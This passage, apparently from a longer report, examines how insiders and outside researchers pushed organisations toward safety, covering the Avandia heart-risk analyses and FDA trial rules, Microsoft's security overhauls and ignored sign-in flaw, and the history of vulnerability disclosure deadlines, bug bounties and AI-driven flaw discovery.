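Nissen, one of the three cardiologists who had re-examined VIGOR, later noticed that patients taking Avandia in several trials seemed to have more heart problems than those on placebo. He and a statistician, Kathy Wolski, searched the internet for more data and found a GSK website with results from over 40 trials, about two-thirds of them unpublished. He tells the story in an interview with a colleague, *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development* (Nissen and Young, 2022). Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, had sued GSK for failing to publish unfavourable trials of an antidepressant, and the settlement required GSK to disclose the results of all its trials, including those of Avandia.

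Nissen had no such register when he studied Vioxx in 2001. He could examine only a handful of trials, and he had to take his placebo group from studies of aspirin. For Avandia, he could use GSK's register to combine the results of dozens of trials without asking the company for permission or waiting for a court to release its files.

A register that listed trials without their results would not have been enough. Gilmartin told the senators that Merck had begun listing its new trials on a government website. Such a list lets outsiders see that a company has started a trial and ask what became of it, but they also need the results. The FDA releases its reviews of the drugs it approves, though Kweder admitted that getting them was cumbersome. These reviews can be very useful to outsiders. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a published trial of Celebrex that reported fewer ulcers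 after six months. The researchers already had results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage.

### What an odds ratio of 1.43 means

In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski published a pooled analysis of 42 trials. The review *Thiazolidinediones*, named after the class of drugs that includes Avandia, reports that they found an odds ratio for heart attacks of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98).

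The odds of a heart attack are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who don't. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same with and without Avandia, and 1.43 means they were 43% higher with it. If 10 in every 1,000 patients on other treatments had a heart attack, about 14 in every 1,000 on Avandia would. The interval means, roughly, that the data fitted anything from a 3% increase in the odds to almost a doubling. For deaths from heart disease the ratio was higher, at 1.64, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, which included the possibility of no effect. Nissen called that increase significant in his interview, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

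The trials were meant to measure blood sugar, and few patients in them had heart attacks. In a later collection of 54 Avandia trials, 15 recorded no major heart problem in any group, according to *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*. A trial without events gives no ratio for comparing the groups, so the analyst must leave it out or make an assumption about it. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warn in their re-analysis, *Rosiglitazone* (Avandia's generic name), that such choices can change the result substantially. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that with some other methods, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, though the estimates still pointed toward harm.

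Uneven dropout rates were another difficulty. In two-thirds of the 54 trials, a larger share of patients left the comparison group than left the Avandia group. The trials had less time to record heart attacks in patients who left early, which could make the other treatments look safer than they were.

Others who combined the trial data reached similar results. Nissen says that the FDA got the same result from its own analysis a few months later, and that GSK turned out to have done one too. These analyses drew on many of the same trials, so they are better evidence that he calculated correctly than that Avandia was dangerous. In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk. European regulators eventually took Avandia off the market, and the FDA severely restricted it.

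### A doubtful alarm and a better rule

In 2000, European regulators asked for a long trial of Avandia's effects on the heart. The results of the trial, called RECORD, came out in 2009. Patients who added Avandia to their treatment had no more heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease combined than patients on standard drugs, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. They did have more heart failure, and *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* describes the result for heart attacks alone as inconclusive. The FDA then asked researchers at Duke University to re-examine the trial case by case. They confirmed the original findings, and the FDA later relaxed its restrictions on the drug.

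Nissen's analysis was therefore a good reason to investigate Avandia but a weak one to ban it. GSK's register listed only totals for each trial, not individual patients' records, so he could not check the diagnoses the way the Duke team did.

By then Nissen's warning had changed the rules for other companies. In 2008 the FDA asked its advisers what it should require of new diabetes drugs, which it had been approving because they lowered blood sugar. Nissen proposed that a company first rule out an 80% increase in the risk of heart problems, and later a 30% increase. To rule out an increase, the whole confidence interval for the drug's risk has to lie below it. Avandia would have failed even the easier test on Nissen's figures, because his interval for heart attacks reached 1.98, a 98% increase. The committee, made up largely of diabetes specialists, backed the proposal, and the FDA began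 to require the trials.

Companies ran the trials, with thousands of patients in each, although critics had predicted that there would be no new diabetes drugs under the rule. The first drugs they tested, DPP-4 inhibitors, did not protect the heart. Later, patients taking empagliflozin had fewer heart problems and fewer deaths than those on placebo, and a trial of liraglutide, from a different class of drugs, also showed a benefit. Nissen had told the committee that trials designed to look for harm might find such benefits. He is describing his own success, and some companies might have tested their drugs' effects on the heart without the rule. But a company that expected approval for lowering blood sugar had little reason to pay for a trial that might reveal a danger.

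The economist Sam Peltzman had treated extra testing as a way to prevent disasters that also delayed good drugs. In this case, doctors also learned from the testing which drugs were good. Companies developing a new diabetes drug now have to compare it with one known to protect the heart, according to Nissen and Young, and researchers have begun running the same kind of trial on drugs for obesity.

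## Microsoft: the security overhaul of 2002 and the lapses found in 2024

Software companies have never needed the kind of approval that drug companies need, so in 2001 Microsoft could sell Windows without showing a regulator that it was secure. Employees and outsiders who wanted safer software had to rely on other kinds of pressure. Microsoft made security its highest priority in 2002 and again in 2024, both times after attackers had embarrassed it.

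### Worms, customers and a book

In 2001, two worms called Code Red and Nimda hit Microsoft's products, copying themselves from one computer to the next. The security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the attacks led some customers to reconsider using Internet Information Services, Microsoft's software for running websites. Outside researchers added to the pressure by publishing flaws they had found.

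Customers had been complaining about security for years. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing them. The Register, a technology news site, complained that it took years of public humiliation for the company to stop its email program, Outlook, from automatically running malicious files. According to *Gates* (Fisher, 2002), Microsoft was also about to launch .NET, a set of tools for building internet software, and needed to repair its reputation first.

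Howard belonged to the Secure Windows Initiative, a small team that helped Microsoft's product groups write safer code. Its advice worked, but the team was too small to advise every group. The groups kept asking the same questions, so Howard and a colleague, David LeBlanc, put the answers in a book, *Writing Secure Code*. In October 2001 the .NET security team asked Howard to look at some flaws it had found. They decided to pause development, train all the engineers and search for more flaws.

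That December, Howard explained security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, in a two-hour meeting and gave him a copy of the book. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had loved it. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, had meanwhile been preparing a company-wide plan, which Gates announced in a memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. When Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". The memo mentioned Howard and LeBlanc's book, which became a rough blueprint for the overhaul, according to TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014).

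In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, the analyst Cherry (2002) counted the overhaul as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. He gave it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the company's top leadership.

Gates would probably have written a similar memo without Howard. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and other attacks, and Mundie was already working on his plan. But without Howard's team, Gates would have had no book to recommend, few people ready to train the engineers, and no earlier pause in development to copy. The team mostly influenced how quickly and competently Microsoft acted once its leaders wanted to.

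### From emergency to routine

Microsoft planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times. Howard and his colleague Steve Lipner describe what followed in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), a paper for other software companies. Windows Server 2003 was already close to completion, so its engineers had to cram work they should have spread over the whole project into a short period. This disrupted schedules, and the paper acknowledges that the work would have been much harder without top management's support.

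Microsoft then turned the emergency work into a routine process called the Security Development Lifecycle. It begins with a security course that engineers take every year, because even graduates who have studied security often know more about cryptography than about buffer overruns. In a buffer overrun, a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold, and an attacker may be able to use the excess to run their own instructions.

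When a group starts planning a product, the central security team assigns it an adviser, called the "security buddy", who stays until release. During design, the engineers build a threat model of each component, listing the assets it has to protect and every way somebody could reach them. For each threat, they estimate the risk and choose a countermeasure. They also try to switch off features that most users don't need, since an attacker can't exploit a feature that isn't running.

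While they write the code, engineers scan it with tools that recognise common mistakes. They also feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks, a technique called fuzzing. Trained colleagues read the code because the tools miss some errors. Once the software works, the group sets aside time for a "security push", in which it examines everything again, including code from earlier versions.

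Two to six months before a product was completed, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review. The team interviewed the product group, rechecked flaws that the group had dismissed as harmless, and tested the product against newly reported attacks on similar software. It also tried to break into major versions. No product covered by the rules could ship without this review. Lipner and Howard say the review also gave top management a picture of how well the product would withstand attack, so it was more than a pass-or-fail test. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product group had to deal with the cause instead of just patching each flaw.

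The reviewers worked for Microsoft but not for the group shipping the product, so they had less reason to overlook a problem to meet a deadline. Howard told eWeek that by 2005 the method was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The exceptions included games for very young children.

### Did the software become safer?

Microsoft developed Windows 2000 without the new method and used most of it for Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins that Microsoft issued in the first year after each release and found fewer serious ones for the newer system. Bulletins for Microsoft's database and email servers also became less frequent after their security pushes. The new version of Internet Information Services needed only one bulletin in two years, for a part that Microsoft did not install by default.

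Lipner and Howard, who had built the method, called it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. Bulletins also cover only the flaws that somebody found and Microsoft acknowledged. The number can fall because researchers have turned to another product, or because they have already found the easy flaws in an old one. The second possibility matters most for the database and email servers, where the comparison was between earlier and later periods of the same product's life. Counts can also understate the value of threat modelling, which prevents engineers from creating some flaws. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned within days of the memo that progress on security would be harder to judge than progress on features.

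James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has won one of Microsoft's awards for security research, wrote for the company's twentieth-anniversary article that exploitable flaws were "definitely harder" to find than they had been two decades earlier, although there were more places to look. Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* reported that experts inside and outside the company had reached a similar conclusion after ten years.

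The method spread because Microsoft gave much of it away. It published the process, some of its tools, and books and courses based on its internal practice. In 2010 Lipner presented a simplified version for other organisations at a conference of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security (Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*). Other companies could therefore copy the insiders' work without being legally required to, but they could also leave out inconvenient parts, such as an independent review just before release.

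### Andrew Harris and the sign-in flaw

Andrew Harris joined Microsoft in 2014 after nearly seven years at the US Defense Department. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a large technology company, he began to study Active Directory Federation Services. This Microsoft product let employees sign in once and then use almost all their work programs, including those in the cloud, which run on a provider's computers. It identified each user with a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Harris found that an intruder who had broken into a customer's own servers could copy the key, forge tokens, and enter the customer's cloud accounts as any employee, leaving almost no trace.

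ProPublica published Harris's account in 2024. He first reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff declined to act because an attacker would first need control of one of the customer's servers. They considered that server the "security boundary", a term the company had not yet formally defined.

Former employees said that product groups listened to the centre more after Gates's memo, but that the centre's influence later faded. It was short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Managers in the product groups earned their pay and promotions by releasing new features.

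Harris then suggested to the group responsible for sign-in products that Microsoft tell customers to turn off single sign-on until it had a better solution. According to Harris, the product manager Mark Morowczynski agreed that the problem was huge but objected that a public warning would alert attackers. Federal employees also signed in with smart cards, which would not get them into the cloud without single sign-on. Annoying the government could cost Microsoft a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Single sign-on also gave Microsoft an advantage over a competitor, Okta, whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalls Morowczynski calling it "a business decision, not a technical one".

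The objection about alerting attackers soon became much weaker. In 2017 the security company CyberArk publicly described the flaw and showed how to exploit it. Harris raised the matter again and got the same answers. Researchers at another company, Mandiant, released tools for the attack in 2019. If Microsoft had kept quiet mainly to avoid helping attackers, it should have warned its customers by then.

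Microsoft was apparently not alone in its judgement. It told ProPublica that its assessment had been reviewed several times and matched the industry consensus, and CyberArk's researchers recalled that colleagues at other companies had been dismissive too. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls. But three people who had worked with Harris remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute the details of his account.

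Harris had more success going directly to a customer. He explained the flaw to a technology official at the New York Police Department, who agreed to turn off single sign-on. He appealed as high as a corporate vice-president inside Microsoft, without result, and left the company in August 2020. He told ProPublica that Microsoft had no equivalent of an inspector general and that employees who found something egregious had "no place to go."

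Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies and companies, many through tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds. The hackers used forged tokens to take data from several agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft now advised customers to turn off single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in a Microsoft product and had forged tokens in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified. Harris's solution would not have prevented the tampering with SolarWinds' updates, but it could have limited what the hackers reached afterwards.

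### The stolen key

The SolarWinds attack did not lead to an overhaul like the one in 2002. Senators did not press Smith when he testified, and Microsoft won part of the Pentagon contract. Its share price more than doubled between the attack's disclosure and mid-2024. Microsoft changed course only after another intrusion, which the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs in detail.

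In May 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government began reading email on Microsoft's cloud service. It accessed the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers got in by forging access tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open government and business mailboxes too.

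The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written using a log that Microsoft offered only with a premium service. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had published a probable explanation in September 2023 but soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

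The board was a panel of government and private experts that the Biden administration had created to study major incidents. It could not compel testimony, but Microsoft and its competitors cooperated. Google, Amazon and Oracle described defences that Microsoft lacked and that could have blocked or exposed this kind of attack. Google had rebuilt its sign-in system after a 2009 intrusion that investigators link to the same hackers. The companies were describing their own systems, but their accounts made it hard to argue that better protection was impractical. The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had "drifted away" from the principle in Gates's memo.

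The intrusion is only limited evidence against the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard had written it for software that customers would run themselves. By 2023 Microsoft was also running the software, and forgetting to retire a key is an operational failure. However, the flaw that let a consumer key open business mailboxes is closer to the kind of error a threat model should catch.

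### Pay, progress reports and an empty board

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. In May 2024, a month after the board published its findings, the company expanded the programme and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in security (Microsoft, *Security above all else*, 2024). Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "Do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority.

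Microsoft also appointed 13 deputy security chiefs, each responsible for particular products, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It later made security part of every employee's performance review, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. These measures addressed the incentives that Harris's former colleagues had blamed. Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, thought the company was beginning to recognize that it could lose customers who no longer trusted its products, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

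Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Its *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical article from 2024, rejects the claim to be the largest such project because Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas in 2002 it had stopped. The Cyber Safety Review Board had asked the company to consider giving security priority over new features until it had made substantial improvements.

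Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026, phishing-resistant login covered 99.97% of user-device combinations at the company. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the programme's objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026) reports that executives also said the change in culture was producing results. Microsoft chose these metrics itself, and they are better evidence of which defences it has installed than of how often intruders get past them.

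In November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day. The company ruled out an attack and blamed a defect it had introduced in July, combined with a surge in traffic and a shortage of working servers. It then reportedly declared a "Code Red" and planned another overhaul, this time of reliability, so that it could deal with major outages within an hour, according to Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*.

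The Cyber Safety Review Board could not examine the outage because it had no members. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025, midway through an investigation of Chinese hacking of American telephone networks, and had not replaced them by November 2026, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The board had never completed a review of an accidental outage and might not have reviewed this one. A senior Republican in the House had complained that it had no safeguard against conflicts of interest. Members of Congress have proposed successors, one of which could issue subpoenas. Until one exists, the public must rely largely on companies' own explanations, which Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, calls self-serving, though perhaps accurate.

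### Why Howard succeeded and Harris did not

Customers in 2001 had seen the worms' damage and could move their websites to another company's software. Harris, by contrast, was warning about an attack that left almost no trace, so customers had no reason to complain. They also found sign-in products harder to replace. Harris's former boss, Nick DiCola, said that customers tended to keep this kind of product "forever", which made Microsoft, in fierce competition with Amazon and Okta, more eager to win them first. That competition encouraged convenience more than security, because customers choosing a sign-in product could tell whether they had to sign in twice more easily than whether somebody could forge a token.

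Howard had two hours with Gates, and Mundie was already working on a plan for the whole company. Harris's superiors sent him back to the response centre that had turned him down. ProPublica does not report that Nadella ever heard about the flaw, but he had staked Microsoft's future on the cloud and made clear that the company needed part of the Pentagon contract, so managers could guess what he wanted. Still, the attention of the person at the top is hard to treat as a separate cause, because Gates and Nadella gave employees almost the same instruction, both after attacks had damaged the company's reputation.

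The remedy's effect on sales probably mattered more. Taking 7,000 programmers off their normal work must have been far more expensive than sending customers a warning. But safer code would help Microsoft sell Windows and .NET to people who were complaining about security, while Harris's warning threatened sales in the business that Microsoft most wanted to expand. Similarly, DuPont had hoped to sell replacements for CFCs but could not easily replace PFOA. Immediately after the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft recommended turning off single sign-on, even though this was still just as inconvenient for federal employees. By then customers knew about the danger, and saying nothing had become the greater commercial risk.

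Howard and Harris each had a remedy ready before Microsoft wanted it. Howard's colleagues were still at the company when the worms made his remedy useful, and they could train engineers within weeks. By the time Microsoft recommended Harris's remedy, he had resigned and the hackers had been inside federal networks for months. Having a remedy ready can shorten the response to a crisis, but it does little for the people harmed first if the company adopts it only after the crisis begins.

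Gates's rule also depended on later executives choosing to enforce it. Governments had made DuPont's withdrawal from CFCs compulsory, but no law required Microsoft to put security ahead of features once the worms were forgotten. The company also adopted its 2024 rule on executive pay voluntarily, so it can drop that rule too.

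## Disclosure deadlines: how outside researchers made software companies fix flaws

Andrew Harris could ask his managers at Microsoft to warn customers about the flaw he had found, but he could not set them a deadline. Researchers outside a software company often can, by reporting a flaw privately to the company (usually called the vendor) and saying when they will publish it. This date, called a disclosure deadline, applies whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw by then.

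### Secrecy or publication

In the 1990s, people who found flaws disagreed about whom to tell. Some told only the vendor, while others practised "full disclosure" and told everyone, including attackers. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers who published flaws came to be seen over that decade as experts companies could trust and employ.

When researchers reported a flaw only to the vendor, the vendor decided when to fix it. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), a blog post by a security researcher, says Microsoft sometimes left flaws unfixed for years. According to the post, researchers kept quiet because Microsoft employed more security experts than anyone else, directly or through consultancies, and could take its business away. The writer had quarrelled with Microsoft over his own research, so he is hardly neutral. But Google's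 researchers, who had much less to fear from Microsoft, were also disappointed. According to Project Zero (2019), the team Google later formed to look for flaws, they let vendors choose the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

Publishing a flaw could also do damage. In 2001 the security company eEye published full details of a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and the Code Red worm then exploited it. A contributor to Politech, an email list, argued that eEye could have announced the problem and told people where to get Microsoft's patch without explaining how the flaw worked. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, accused researchers of supplying "blueprints for building these weapons". He managed Microsoft's security response centre, which later turned Harris away. The month after Culp's essay appeared,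 the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001), that Microsoft was forming a coalition to put Culp's ideas into practice.

The compromise was to report a flaw privately and set a deadline for publishing it. This gives the vendor time to write a patch before attackers learn the details, but keeps it from delaying indefinitely. The researcher needs no authority over the vendor, only information the vendor wants kept private for a while. People disagreed about how long the deadline should be. CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, allowed 45 days. By 2015 Yahoo allowed 90 and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120, according to Google (2015).

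### Does publication make vendors patch sooner?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, a website where researchers published flaws. Some of the flaws were public before a patch existed, while others were known only to the vendor. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw each day, the patch would take 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would shorten the average to 40 days.

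Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner. They took longer to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed, which suggests that the source of the disclosure mattered as well as the publicity.

However, researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so raw comparisons can mislead. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long flaws in the team's data from 2001 to 2003 had stayed unpatched, and the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. If researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors hurried to fix them, secrecy would look more effective than it was. The 2010 analysis adjusted for severity and type of vendor, but it could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Publication probably does speed up repairs, though the figure of two and a half times is less certain.

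Arora, Krishnan and colleagues also studied attackers. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), they found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure but that attacks also became more frequent, at least for a time. This is a good argument for a deadline, which puts pressure on the vendor from the first day and means that most flaws have a patch before attackers read about them.

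Vendors have a financial reason to care about disclosure. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) estimated that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% when somebody announced a flaw in its product. The fall was larger if the vendor had no patch ready.

### Project Zero

Google formed Project Zero in 2014. Its researchers are insiders at Google but outsiders at the other companies whose software they examine. Because Google pays their salaries, a vendor cannot pressure them by threatening to withdraw business, as it once could with a consultant.

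For most of its history, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. A vendor that had scheduled a patch but needed a little longer could have another 14 days. If a vendor refused to fix the flaw, the team published the details along with its assessment of the vendor's reasons. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days.

Vendors mostly complied. Google reported in February 2015 that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the first 154 flaws they fixed, and for 95% of those reported after the start of October 2014. According to Project Zero, it had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws by July 2025 and had published only 95 of them without a patch. The two-week extension accounts for part of this record. After it was introduced, vendors missed the 90-day deadline for 298 flaws but fixed 238 of them in the next two weeks, so they seem to have planned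 around the date.

Vendors also repaired flaws faster, taking an average of 67 days in 2019 and 52 days in 2021, according to Schoen (2022), a member of the team. A change in the mix of vendors does not explain the fall, because applying the 2021 repair times to the 2019 mix gives an average of about 53 days. But roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from a catch-all group of smaller vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29, and Schoen warns that the team may have looked at different companies within that group. Microsoft improved from 85 days to 76 and Apple from 71 to 64, and these smaller gains are probably closer to what established vendors achieved.

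Even a real improvement in these figures may overstate the gain to users. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fixed the flaws it reported at the expense of those reported by people who had set no deadline. If an engineer puts off a serious flaw to fix a lesser one that has a deadline, the figures improve but the software becomes less safe. The team responds that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to hire enough people to handle all the reports.

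Microsoft complained in January 2015 after Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's regular monthly patch was due. Errata Security thought the complaint self-serving but agreed that the rule was harder on Microsoft, because Google could test and ship a change much faster. Later figures fit that view. Microsoft took 83 days on average to fix a flaw between 2019 and 2021, while Google took 44. A month after the dispute, Google introduced the 14-day extension, so the vendors had some influence over the terms too.

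Others have doubted Google's motives. Schneier on Security's *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability* (2017) credited the threat of publication with making vendors patch, but raised the question of how much pressure Project Zero was under to find embarrassing flaws in competitors' products. The team gives Google the same deadlines as everyone else, and about 16% of its reports from 2019 to 2021 concerned Google software. It also withholds its reports from most other Google staff until they are public. These rules protect vendors from unequal treatment once the team has found a flaw, but they do less to show how its researchers choose which products to examine.

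In July 2025 the team began to apply pressure earlier. It announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and give the deadline, without technical details (Willis, 2025). The change was mainly meant to help companies further down the supply chain. When a chip maker fixes a flaw in its driver, phone makers still have to add the fix to their own software, and they may not know that one is coming. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives a mixed assessment, in part because Google benefits when people lose confidence in its rivals.

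A deadline works best on a vendor that accepts it has something to fix. The most a deadline can threaten is publication, and CyberArk's publication of the sign-in flaw Harris had found still did not persuade Microsoft to act. Microsoft was reluctant to give advice that could cost it sales.

### Paying the people who find flaws

Mozilla and Google were paying outsiders for flaws by 2010, but Microsoft refused to. Katie Moussouris, who had joined Microsoft in 2007 and worked with outside researchers, spent several years persuading the company to do the same. She noticed from the reports reaching Microsoft that researchers were increasingly selling flaws to brokers instead of reporting them directly. But brokers had little interest in test versions of software, because few people used them. So many researchers held flaws back until the final version came out, when a flaw was worth more to a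 buyer and cost Microsoft more to repair.

Moussouris proposed that Microsoft pay for flaws at a time when no one else was offering to buy them. In June 2013 Microsoft offered up to $11,000 for flaws reported in the first 30 days of the Internet Explorer 11 browser preview, and up to $100,000 for new methods of bypassing Windows' built-in defences. These offers, known as bug bounties, gave people who might otherwise have embarrassed Microsoft a reason to help it before release. Moussouris influenced when Microsoft started paying and what it paid for, though it would probably have started eventually because its rivals already paid. She had evidence from inside the company that an outside critic could not have collected. In 2014 she left for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, and she later helped the US Defense Department set up its own.

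A vendor that pays for reports can also attach conditions to the money. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that the drone maker DJI had exposed customers' data, and the company offered him $30,000. He turned it down because he thought the terms would stop him from talking about his work, and he published his account. A researcher who needed the money more might have accepted. Researchers who agree to publish only with the vendor's consent give up the deadline, so the vendor can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw.

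Uber used its bounty programme to conceal a data theft in 2016. Two hackers took data on 57 million customers and drivers and demanded payment. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the programme, and they signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but the company did not disclose the new one until a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation.

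### When AI finds the flaws

Disclosure deadlines depend on flaws being difficult to find, so that a flaw reported privately stays secret for a few months. By 2026, finding flaws was no longer difficult. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, describes the change in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He had taught his team that outside researchers deserved quick replies and credit because they offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, can get the same results from an AI model, and so can attackers. He thinks the difficult work is deciding which of the possible flaws are real.

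Google's team has changed its rules accordingly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. On 13 November 2026 it began publishing flaws 90 days after reporting them, with a few exceptions, such as flaws already under attack. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team had tried a flat 90 days in 2020 but changed the rule a year later to give users 30 days to install a patch before it published the details (Willis, 2021). It has now dropped that 30-day period because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from the patch almost at once.

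Vendors persuaded the team not to cut the deadline immediately. They warned that attackers would find out about flaws while companies were still learning to patch faster, and that engineers would again fix the flaws the team reported before more serious ones. They also thought some companies might decide they could never meet the shorter deadline and stop trying.

The AI company Anthropic is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives as one reason that others are rediscovering the same flaws at a rising rate. The security company VulnCheck found some evidence of this in Anthropic's public records, which list 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them.

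The people receiving the reports probably cannot keep up. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, and knew of patches for 97, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, according to Anthropic (2026). Even if all those patches were for flaws reported by May, the known patches would cover at most 39% of that first batch after more than five months. By comparison, vendors fixed about 96% of the flaws Project Zero reported in time.

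The gap is partly due to who gets the reports. Project Zero has dealt mainly with Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have paid security staff and a share price to protect. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, ended its bug bounty in February 2026 after receiving reports that AI had made up. The reports then improved, but that did not reduce the work. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess and that better ones take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

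Anthropic had also not enforced its own deadline. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This was considerate towards volunteers, though a vendor that has seen one deadline pass without consequences may doubt the next. But publishing the flaws would not have given the maintainers more time to work on them. Anthropic says it will send a patch with its reports where possible and agree on a pace before sending many to one project, which may help volunteers more than a shorter deadline would.

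Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI should not displace a process based on people and trust. Red Hat sells open-source software to businesses and would have to ship many of the fixes, so it has an interest in more time. But the argument for more time depends on attackers not finding the same flaw in the meantime, and they are more likely to find it as more people run the same models.

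### Browser makers and web certificates

Researchers who set a disclosure deadline can embarrass a vendor, but they can't stop it from selling its products. Employees of web browser companies have had the power to stop sales by companies in one industry.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Businesses called certificate authorities sell these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If Chrome stops trusting an authority, visitors to websites that use its certificates see a full-page security warning, so website owners stop buying from that authority.

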